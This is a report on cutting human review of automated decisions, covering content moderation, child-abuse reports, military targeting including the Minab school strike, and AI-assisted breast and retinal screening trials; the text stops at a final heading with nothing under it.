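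Meta's best figure is one the law doesn't require. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company estimates that about one in ten of its removals worldwide was wrong, with more than 90% of removals correct on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of everything users posted. According to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, they amounted to at least 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months.

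This estimate predates most of the announced changes, so it provides a baseline. If Meta keeps publishing it, measured in the same way and broken down by language and by type of decision-maker, outsiders could see whether the new models have reduced mistakes. Automation can also go wrong quickly. In the following quarter, the rate of mistakes was stable except for a brief period when a software bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

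### Child-abuse reports that nobody has opened

Some of a platform's flags reach the police. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports, called CyberTips, to investigators. Meta's platforms sent over 2 million CyberTips in the third quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth. In 2026, US child-abuse investigators testified that many of the tips Meta generates automatically are unusable.

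Testimony does not establish what share of the tips is useless, since an investigator sees only those that reach one unit. But the complaint makes sense, because if a platform reports what its software flags without having a person check it first, the police become the expert reviewers. Each false flag then takes up investigators' time that could have gone to a child in danger, while adding to the platform's published total. Meta's March 2026 statement lists reports to law enforcement among the decisions in which people keep a key role, but does not specify whether this includes reports to NCMEC.

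Removing human review also creates a legal problem. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before they search private files. Under an exception for private searches, they may repeat a search that a private company has already done, but may not go further. An officer may therefore open a picture that an employee has already opened. If only software has examined the picture, an officer who opens it may learn more than the company knew, and so go further than its search.

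In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court in California threw out evidence and a conviction because an officer had opened four email attachments without a warrant. Google's software had matched the attachments to images that employees had earlier classified as child abuse, but no employee had opened Wilson's attachments. The court held that the officer's search went beyond Google's, because the match had given Google only a label, while the officer saw what the pictures showed.

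Other federal appeals courts had allowed similar searches without a warrant in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020), reasoning that a reliable hash match leaves an officer almost nothing new to learn. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), a federal appeals court in New York agreed with *Wilson* that a warrant was needed but let the prosecution use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

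All four cases involved matches, so somebody had seen a copy of the picture before. When a classifier flags a new picture, employees may never have seen it, and the argument for opening it without a warrant is weaker. The police can apply for a warrant, but they have little more than the classifier's result to persuade a judge.

An employee who opens the file before reporting it avoids the problem and can discard obvious mistakes. About 2 million of Meta's reports in the last quarter of 2025 concerned shared photos and videos. At 30 seconds each, looking at one file per report would take about 16,700 hours, the work of roughly 35 full-time employees for the quarter. Meta would need considerably more people than that, because nobody should spend whole working days looking at such pictures.

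## What is known about cutting the staff who check military targets?

Armed forces also use software to build long lists of possible targets and people to check them, but a mistaken air strike can't be reversed on appeal. There is less public evidence than for benefits or online moderation, and most of it comes from anonymous officials. They describe very hasty checks in Israel, and deep staff cuts in the United States before a strike that destroyed a school. Nobody has shown how many deaths fuller checking would have prevented.

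### From database to strike

A target can be a person or a place. Software can find people by comparing phone records and contacts with those of known fighters. For places, analysts keep a database of sites, each with a location and a label such as "naval base". US forces use the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, to combine such records with satellite images and other intelligence. The system has more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation.

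Traditionally, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review a proposed target, but they may all rely on the same faulty record. If the record wrongly lists a building as a naval base, a lawyer may reason correctly from it that attacking the building would be lawful.

Civilian-harm specialists are more likely to bring in other information. According to a letter from U.S. senators to the defence secretary (2026), they map where civilians are, analyse the risks of an operation and advise commanders on the use of force.

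### Lavender and the 20-second check

Yuval Abraham described the best-known case of hasty checking in *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 article for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, software that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people. The officers said that before the war, the army had targeted individuals at home only if they were senior commanders, and had investigated each one at length.

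About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that 90% had links to militant groups. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women fighters.

The reported 10% error rate is the share of marked names that were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The number wrongly killed is different, because the army did not strike everyone on the list, and strikes on homes also killed relatives and neighbours who had never been on it. The officers also said the army sometimes lowered the score required to mark someone, in which case the 10% rate would no longer apply.

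Confirming that the person is a man catches only mistakes that involve women. The officers also described mistakes involving men who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and this check would have missed all of them. If the account is accurate, the review was nominal. At 20 seconds per name, 26 people could check all 37,000 names in one eight-hour day. At five minutes per name, the same team would have needed about 15 such days.

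The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. The two accounts disagree more about what the analysts did than about the software. If analysts accept whichever names a database ranks highest, the database is in practice selecting the targets. Figures on how many names the analysts rejected would help settle the disagreement, but the military has not released any.

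### How many civilian-protection staff the Pentagon cut

In August 2021 an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives. The Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm the following year, and Congress required it to set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut this work heavily in 2025. Published figures for the cuts differ mainly because they cover different units; the sources are the senators' letter, NDTV, ProPublica and The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.

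| Unit | Reported change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | From 40 staff to 9 during 2025 | The Intercept |
| Team at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East | From 10 to 1 | The Intercept |
| Civilian-harm staff at all the combatant commands | Cut by more than 90% | U.S. Senate |
| Civilian-harm office at Joint Special Operations Command | Closed | U.S. Senate |
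| The Pentagon's civilian-protection work as a whole | Cut by about 90%, leaving fewer than 20 people | ProPublica for the share, NDTV for both |

*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) describes the cut at the Center as "some two-thirds", but a cut from 40 to 9 is 78%. If fewer than 20 people remained after a 90% cut, the whole effort had employed fewer than 200. CENTCOM reportedly rebuilt its team for the war with Iran, but the senators had to ask when, so it is unclear how many specialists the command had when the war began.

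The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives. Officials at the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspectors that the cuts increased the risk of civilian casualties, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*. These officials know the work well, but they gave no measurements to support their judgement.

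### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and 95 wounded. The senators' letter gives a death toll of 175.

The school stood on land that a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had once occupied. According to NDTV, walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted walls. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images in which the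 school did not appear. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, because images from 2019 should have shown the same pitch.

The problem may have been much wider than one school. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that staff were supposed to recheck developed targets every three to five years. He said many records had gone much longer without review and that senior officials accepted this. The claim rests on one man's testimony, though other reporting also describes the Minab record as long out of date.

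The Pentagon has not published its own explanation. In March an unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). Members of Congress say that a general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the full report in April and that CENTCOM has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there were no updates. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news reported that the cause was still undisclosed.

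United Nations investigators saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

### What part AI played

The school was entered into Maven under its old label, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says that people make the final decision.

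Officials gave journalists two different accounts of what went wrong. Those who spoke to Bloomberg said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency".

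In the first account, staff trusted an automated check that may not have existed, while in the second, the check worked and people overrode it. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program or reached different people. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. That would help staff who had no warning but do little if commanders ignore warnings.

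Maven can also make mistakes of its own. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures measure image recognition in an older version, whereas the known fault at Minab was a wrong label in a database.

A 2019 strike in Syria is a better example of a detection that led straight to an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

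### Would the missing specialists have saved the school?

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. A larger staff could have prevented the strike only if someone had sent them the site, they had looked beyond the main database and finished in time, and a commander had accepted their objection.

The staff who check targets would probably have found the school if they had looked, since it operated openly and anyone could buy the satellite images. It is less certain that the site would have been sent to them, because their review was not mandatory. The Pentagon had also removed specialists from the teams that develop targets, where they would have been more likely to see it.

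Specialists would have had little time to check the targets, since US forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. At half an hour per target, ten specialists working ten hours a day could have checked 1,000 targets in five days, while one would have needed 50 days. But the planners had chosen the school in advance and were not reacting to an attack. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing targets chosen in advance is different from making quick decisions in combat.

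Getting the commander's consent may have been the biggest obstacle. If CNN's sources are right, officials were already ignoring warnings about old data. A defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the specialists would have saved the school about one time in four.

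The wrong label also predates the cuts. It went uncorrected from 2023 to early 2025, while the Center was growing, although the Defense Intelligence Agency was responsible for maintaining the database. In 1999, before Maven or the Center existed, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, as Thompson and colleagues recall. The United States blames that bombing on out-of-date maps.

Current and former members of the programme told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths in Iran, but they thought it could have made a difference by starting inquiries at once. Sources told CNN that short-staffing was a likely contributing factor. The Pentagon has not publicly said whether it was, and refers to its unfinished investigation. The cuts removed one realistic chance of catching the error, but the evidence doesn't establish that they caused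 the strike.

### Cost, speed and policy

Current and former staff told ProPublica that the Pentagon scrapped the programme because it did not fit Hegseth's doctrine of "lethality". Saving money does not seem to have been the main reason for the staff cuts. The budget for civilian protection did shrink, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm. But even if each of 200 people cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $40 million, less than a thousandth of the $48 billion that the Pentagon estimated for operations and munitions in the war, according to 72news.

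Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to settle the targets before the strike. That demand was separate from the staff cuts, so a full team would have faced the same deadline. With more time, the remaining analysts might have checked the age of the images themselves.

The Center has meanwhile developed an AI assistant for assessing where civilians are. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time these assessments took by 97%. The Pentagon has not published figures on whether the faster assessments were as accurate as the slower ones.

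### Why there is no error rate

In May 2026 Cooper told senators that Minab was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of after more than 13,600 American strikes. The Intercept notes that Airwars had recorded more than 300 such incidents in Iran. These counts equal about 0.007% and 2% of the number of strikes, but neither percentage is an error rate, because Cooper's count excludes reports that his command could not corroborate, and the Airwars count may include Israeli attacks and strikes that hit the intended military target but also killed civilians nearby.

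Death tolls cannot isolate the effect of the cuts either. Airwars recorded at least 224 civilians reportedly killed during 52 days of American strikes in Yemen in 2025, almost as many as in the previous 23 years. The Pentagon was dismantling civilian protection at the time, but it was also bombing Yemen far more intensively than before.

Neither the Pentagon nor any outside group has published an error rate for American strikes before or after the cuts. A proper comparison would need a record of every strike, showing what planners believed the target was, what it turned out to be, who reviewed it and for how long. It would also need a record of the targets that reviewers rejected, because strikes that were called off don't appear in casualty counts. The abandoned database, which was meant to track civilian harm, could have supplied some of this information.

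## When can fewer people review without more errors?

The strongest evidence for cutting human review comes from breast screening. In a randomised trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, radiologists who used AI did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and recalled hardly any more healthy women. The AI replaced part of the first look at the images, but radiologists still decided which women to recall for tests. Some clinics that screen for diabetic eye disease let software clear patients without human review, but they also refer positive results to a specialist.

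### Two readers and a discussion

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the Swedish procedure, in which the two radiologists work independently. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists, not necessarily the same ones, hold a consensus discussion and decide whether to recall the woman. A recalled woman has further imaging. If the suspicion remains, a doctor takes a tissue sample (a biopsy) for a pathologist to examine.

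People do both jobs in this two-stage pipeline. The readers are a broad filter, since one suspicious reading is enough to flag a scan, and the discussion is the expert review. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports data on 122,969 Norwegian examinations. Of these, 8.8% went to discussion and 3.2% led to a recall, so almost two-thirds of the flags were dismissed in discussion. Screening found cancer in about 0.6% of the examinations.

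Most of the work is reading the mammograms, because each woman's must be read twice. Hospitals have long hoped that software could do one of the readings. However, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo and colleagues, 2012) found too little evidence that one radiologist using the detection programs of the time could do as well as two.

### Fewer readings in the MASAI trial

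*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by a program called Transpara. The program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total.

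Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they turned on the program's marks around suspicious spots only after reading the images. The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists' judgment. The luggage experiments showed that people who expect few targets report fewer, so a low score should reduce false alarms and a high score should make a radiologist less likely to overlook a cancer.

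| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus discussions | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The program could not recall anyone. A radiologist read every scan, and two radiologists discussed the difficult ones. The researchers told the radiologists to recall every woman in the highest-risk group, roughly the top 1%, unless the flag was obviously false. But the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women, dismissing about 400 of the program's most confident flags. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant 3,800 recalls.

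### What the missed cancers show

Interval cancers, in the last row of the table, are a better test of whether radiologists missed fewer cancers than the number of cancers found. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This is good evidence that having one radiologist instead of two read most of the scans did no great harm, but weak evidence that it reduced missed cancers.

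ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening detected 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without, so sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Two randomly chosen groups of the same size should have had about the same number of cancers, but screening with AI found 76 more, while only 11 fewer appeared as interval cancers. The other 65 or so would presumably have been found later, or never. If the AI group's 82 interval cancers are measured against the control group's total of 355, sensitivity is about 77%, so roughly half of the improvement comes from the larger count of cancers.

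Whether finding more cancers helped the women depends on the type of cancer. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and finding those early can make treatment easier. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which are abnormal cells that have not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these never become dangerous. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade, where unnecessary treatment is most likely, but nine more cases of the intermediate grade.

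The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, and the trial used one AI product and one make of scanner. Fourteen of the sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience. A programme with junior staff could get a worse result, since inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled in the experiment with false AI suggestions.

### AI alone, before and after the discussion

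In the ScreenTrustCAD study, Dembrower and colleagues tested a bolder change at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion. Since all three had read every mammogram, the researchers could work out afterwards what would have happened if only some of them had.

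| First readers | Sent to discussion | Of these, without cancer | Recalled after discussion | Of these, without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 3,854 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 4,711 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 2,916 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 5,733 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

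With AI as the only first reader and the discussion kept in place, screening would have found almost as many cancers as with two radiologists and recalled fewer than half as many healthy women. Without the discussion, the hospital would have recalled every woman the program flagged, including 2,916 healthy women, more than twice as many as under ordinary double reading. The discussion raised the program's precision from 8% to 29%.

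Replacing one radiologist with AI halves the number of readings but increases the number of discussions by 868, or 21%. Replacing both would remove about 111,000 readings and leave 3,162 discussions. No doctor would then look at most of the mammograms, and Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that this raises questions of responsibility and public acceptance.

The figures for AI alone are less certain than those for the combinations. During the discussion, radiologists knew whether their colleagues had seen anything, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more willing to dismiss a scan that only the AI had flagged. In a real programme with AI as the only first reader, nobody would have that information, so the radiologists might recall more healthy women and find a few more cancers. The programme would also need to reconsider the threshold, because the researchers had chosen it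 for AI working alongside a radiologist. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer than 2,916 false flags but missed more cancers.

The study also shows that AI and radiologists combine well because their errors overlap only partly. The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, and the radiologists flagged 23 that the AI had not. The discussion also helped because it drew on medical histories as well as the images.

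### Scans that nobody might need to read

The largest of the studies, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites and is reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). The AI program tagged more than half of the scans as normal before anyone read them. It also showed a "safety net" alert when a radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious but the program had classified it as highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every scan, and a consensus conference still decided on recalls.

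The study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. These figures depend on a heavy statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. Before the adjustment, the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The researchers tested their method in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial like MASAI is more convincing because it doesn't need this adjustment.

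The results for individual alerts are easier to interpret. Radiologists saw the safety-net alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of those women had cancer.

In the AI group, the program tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, so about 99% of these recalls were unnecessary. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Compared with ordinary double reading, the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. Radiologists did read these scans, spending an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on any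 other scan, but nobody measured how long the same scans would have taken without AI.

The 20 cancers are also a minimum, because they exclude any that both the program and the radiologists missed. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* suggests more caution. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in full health. Compared with conventional screening, using one radiologist plus AI for every woman gained 8.8 QALYs and saved €8,439 in screening costs. Leaving the low-risk scans to AI alone saved €29,376 but gained only 5.2 QALYs. Removing the radiologist from those scans therefore saves about €5,800 for every QALY given up, far less than rich countries' health services usually pay to gain one.

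### Retinal screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and regular photographs reveal the damage early enough to treat it. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI that needs no doctor to interpret the image. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) of 90.7% in a trial of about 900 patients. Unusually, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. The software is autonomous only in deciding who should see a specialist, and it doesn't give a final diagnosis. An expert examines patients with a positive result, but those with a negative result may go home without a doctor having seen the photograph.

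That examination matters because serious disease is rare among the people screened. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, a small study from 2018, compared an AI system with an ophthalmologist on 193 patients. The ophthalmologist found disease that needed a referral in only 2 of them. The AI system flagged both and correctly cleared 92% of the others, but it also wrongly flagged 15 patients.

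In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) show that reducing expert review can increase missed diagnoses. Three retina specialists graded 6,904 photographs, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if each specialist had seen only the ones that an AI system flagged. For diabetic eye disease, the specialists' workload would have fallen to about 8% of the photographs, but sensitivity would have fallen from 91.7% to 88.4%. The pipeline would miss about 12 of every 100 diseased eyes, compared with 8 for a specialist who looked at everything. False positives could only decrease, since the AI never added a diagnosis that the specialist had not made. The calculation excluded photographs on which the other two specialists disagreed, which were probably among the hardest, so the error rates in practice could be higher.

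Comparing software with a specialist who examines everyone is only fair if patients reach the specialist. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an AI examination during their ordinary diabetes appointment completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye clinic. Suppose 100 patients have the disease and complete examinations at the same rates as everyone else. A perfect specialist at the clinic would find 22 cases, while software with a sensitivity of 87% would find 87. Under these conditions, using software instead of a specialist for the first examination reduces missed cases even if the software is less accurate.

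Faster results can also make patients more likely to attend follow-up appointments. In Rwanda, 51.5% of patients who heard the AI's result immediately kept their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait for a person to grade the images. In the ACCESS trial, 64% of patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye specialist. The rest did not, so a pipeline can also lose true cases between its two stages.

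### When full automation is cheapest

*When Machines Will Take Over?* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and Mookerjee, 2023) models a hospital's choice of how to read mammograms. The hospital can leave every scan to an expert, let AI clear the low-risk scans and pass the rest to an expert (delegation), or let AI decide who needs follow-up tests (automation). It pays for the software, the expert's reading and the follow-up tests, and faces an expected legal cost for every missed cancer.

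An expert's reading is worth paying for only if the expert is good enough at telling true cases from false ones. Write $Se$ for the expert's sensitivity and $F$ for the expert's false positive rate, with $c_{\text{read}}$, $c_{\text{follow}}$ and $c_{\text{miss}}$ for the three costs. Delegation can be the cheapest arrangement only if

$$Se - F > \frac{c_{\text{read}}\;c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{follow}}\,(c_{\text{miss}} - c_{\text{follow}})}$$

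Since a missed cancer costs far more than a follow-up test, the right-hand side is close to the price of a reading divided by the price of a follow-up test. At the American prices in the paper, about $167 and $1,224, that is roughly 0.14. The radiologists in a study the paper cites had a sensitivity of 73% and a false positive rate of 4%. The difference is 0.69, well above 0.14, so they meet the condition.

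When the condition holds and expert screening is worth its cost, experts alone are cheapest if the AI is weak, delegation if it is moderately accurate, and automation if it is very accurate. When the condition fails, delegation is never cheapest, and the hospital should use either the expert or the AI alone.

The legal cost of missed cancers can make it cheaper for a hospital to skip the expert's reading. For a woman whose scan has a 5% chance of showing cancer, going straight to follow-up costs $1,224. Having an expert read the scan first costs $167 plus an average of $91 for follow-up, which saves $966, but there is a 1.35% chance that the expert will dismiss a real cancer. The reading therefore saves money only if a missed cancer costs the hospital less than about $71,500 on average. Ahsen and colleagues put the average settlement at about $756,000 in 2020 prices, so dropping the expert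 would become cheaper once slightly under one in ten missed cancers led to such a payment.

That calculation leaves out harm to the woman and counts a false positive only as the price of the hospital's follow-up test. The paper justifies this with the finding that about 93% of breast-screening lawsuits concern delayed diagnoses. A programme that also counted anxiety and unneeded biopsies would keep its experts for longer. The model also assumes that the expert's errors are independent of the AI's, which may make delegation look better than it is. It omits a mixed arrangement in which AI clears the lowest scores, recalls women with the highest and refers the middle to an expert, although the two-threshold rule for handing cases over suggests that this would often be cheaper than any of the three.

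### Can a second AI replace the expert?

A second AI model costs little and doesn't get tired, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the filter. Developers often train models on much of the same material, using similar methods and labels from similar sources. Some also train new models on the output of existing ones. If a misconception is common in the shared material, both models may learn it, and the second will then confirm the filter's error with high confidence.

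Li and Hai measured an average correlation of around 0.6 between openly available language models from different families. Suppose the invented agency with a million cases replaces its reviewers with a model that has the same 5% false positive rate. If the two models' scores for innocent cases follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.6, the second model would confirm about 40% of the filter's false flags. The agency would take roughly 8,000 wrong actions, up from 995 with the reviewers but down from 19,900 with no second stage. A second model therefore helps, but it is a poor replacement for a reviewer with independent evidence.

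Models can also miss the same errors. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, and developers use a second language model to check the drafts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such checkers detect missing information. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

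The researchers counted how often a checker scored the flawed copy below the sound one, where 50% is chance. Across eight designs, this happened 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. When a checker saw a single note, as it would in practice, no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect ones. This is a serious weakness because published audits have found that omissions are the most common error in AI-written notes. Doctors don't seem to share this weakness, as physicians in a separate experiment cited by Fox and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors.

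Fox and colleagues suggest that a missing fact leaves the model with nothing to examine. Rewording the instructions, taking a vote among several answers and optimising the instructions automatically all failed to produce useful detection. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts established in the conversation and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version did this in separate steps and detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of the sound notes. Another did everything in a single request and detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost.

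Even the better version missed almost two-thirds of the flawed notes, and neither version worked when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Still, a model reviewer is more useful when it gets a list of specific things to verify than when it has to decide whether a file looks right. The same kind of list would help a hurried human reviewer.

### Conditions that made the cuts safe

In breast screening, a biopsy establishes whether a recalled woman has cancer, whatever the radiologist or the software thought. Results in retinal screening depend more on definitions. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of IDx-DR on patients with type 2 diabetes in which its sensitivity for disease that needs a referral was 91% by one grading standard and 68% by another, with the same software and patients. Automated fraud detection is harder still to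 check, because the agency has to establish what somebody intended.

The data and the software also have to stay the same, or somebody has to notice when they change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the program used in MASAI. The newer one gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. If a hospital kept the rule of two readers for a score of 10, the update would therefore change which women got a second reader. Dembrower and colleagues also got a different result than they planned. They set their threshold on archived images to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, and the increase in practice was larger, though it could as easily have been smaller.

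Software can also fail. In MASAI, it could not process 342 examinations, so two radiologists read each one in the usual way. A programme that had dismissed half of its radiologists would find it harder to do this during a long breakdown.

Missed cancers are usually found later, when a woman notices a lump or another screening reveals the tumour. In Sweden, researchers can use the cancer registry to connect the diagnosis with the earlier scan. MASAI's researchers needed two years of follow-up after each woman's screening, and PRAIM's will need two to three years to learn how many cancers the German programme missed. Benefit agencies and online platforms have no comparable register. If a claimant repays money they didn't owe and doesn't appeal, the agency's records look the same as if they had owed it.

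Finally, the successful programmes kept people to review positive results. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, an economic model, estimates that AI alone would miss 85 cancers, compared with 144 under conventional double reading, but would produce 4,097 false positives and cost 1.35 million Singapore dollars more. AI that assisted a human reader had the best economic result. A false positive in screening leads to another test, whereas at Michigan's unemployment agency it led to a penalty. HMRC's restarted Child Benefit programme, in which staff check a flag before suspending any payment, is closer to medical screening.

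## What should be tested, and what does the law require, before review is removed?

If an organisation has no biopsies or cancer register to check its filter against, it has to produce the evidence itself by comparing the filter's decisions with careful human ones while the reviewers are still in charge. The filter's discards are the hardest to check because missed cases are so rare among them. Passing such tests doesn't make it legal to remove the reviewers. As of December 2026, some laws require a qualified person to make certain decisions, others only let people request human review afterwards, and very few require anyone to measure errors.

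### Recording what reviewers reject

Evidence is easiest to collect from the reviewers' daily work. For each flag, the agency should store the filter's score, the reviewer's verdict, the fact that settled it and where the reviewer found that fact. Suppose the invented agency's million cases arrive over one year, so that its reviewers reject 19,355 of 24,400 flags. If 12,000 of the rejected flags are false ones that a payroll record disproves, software could look up that record. But if the agency automated that check and dismissed the reviewers, about 7,900 wrong actions would remain, eight times as many as now. Reviewers currently prevent most of these in other ways, such as telephoning the claimant.

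Anyone using such a log to measure errors is treating the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so a more thorough team should re-examine some of the files without knowing the first verdict. In the invented agency, about 2% of the rejected flags are true cases and 20% of the confirmed ones are false. A sample of 500 files from each group would contain about 12 mistakes among the rejected flags and 99 among the confirmed ones.

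### Running the filter in parallel

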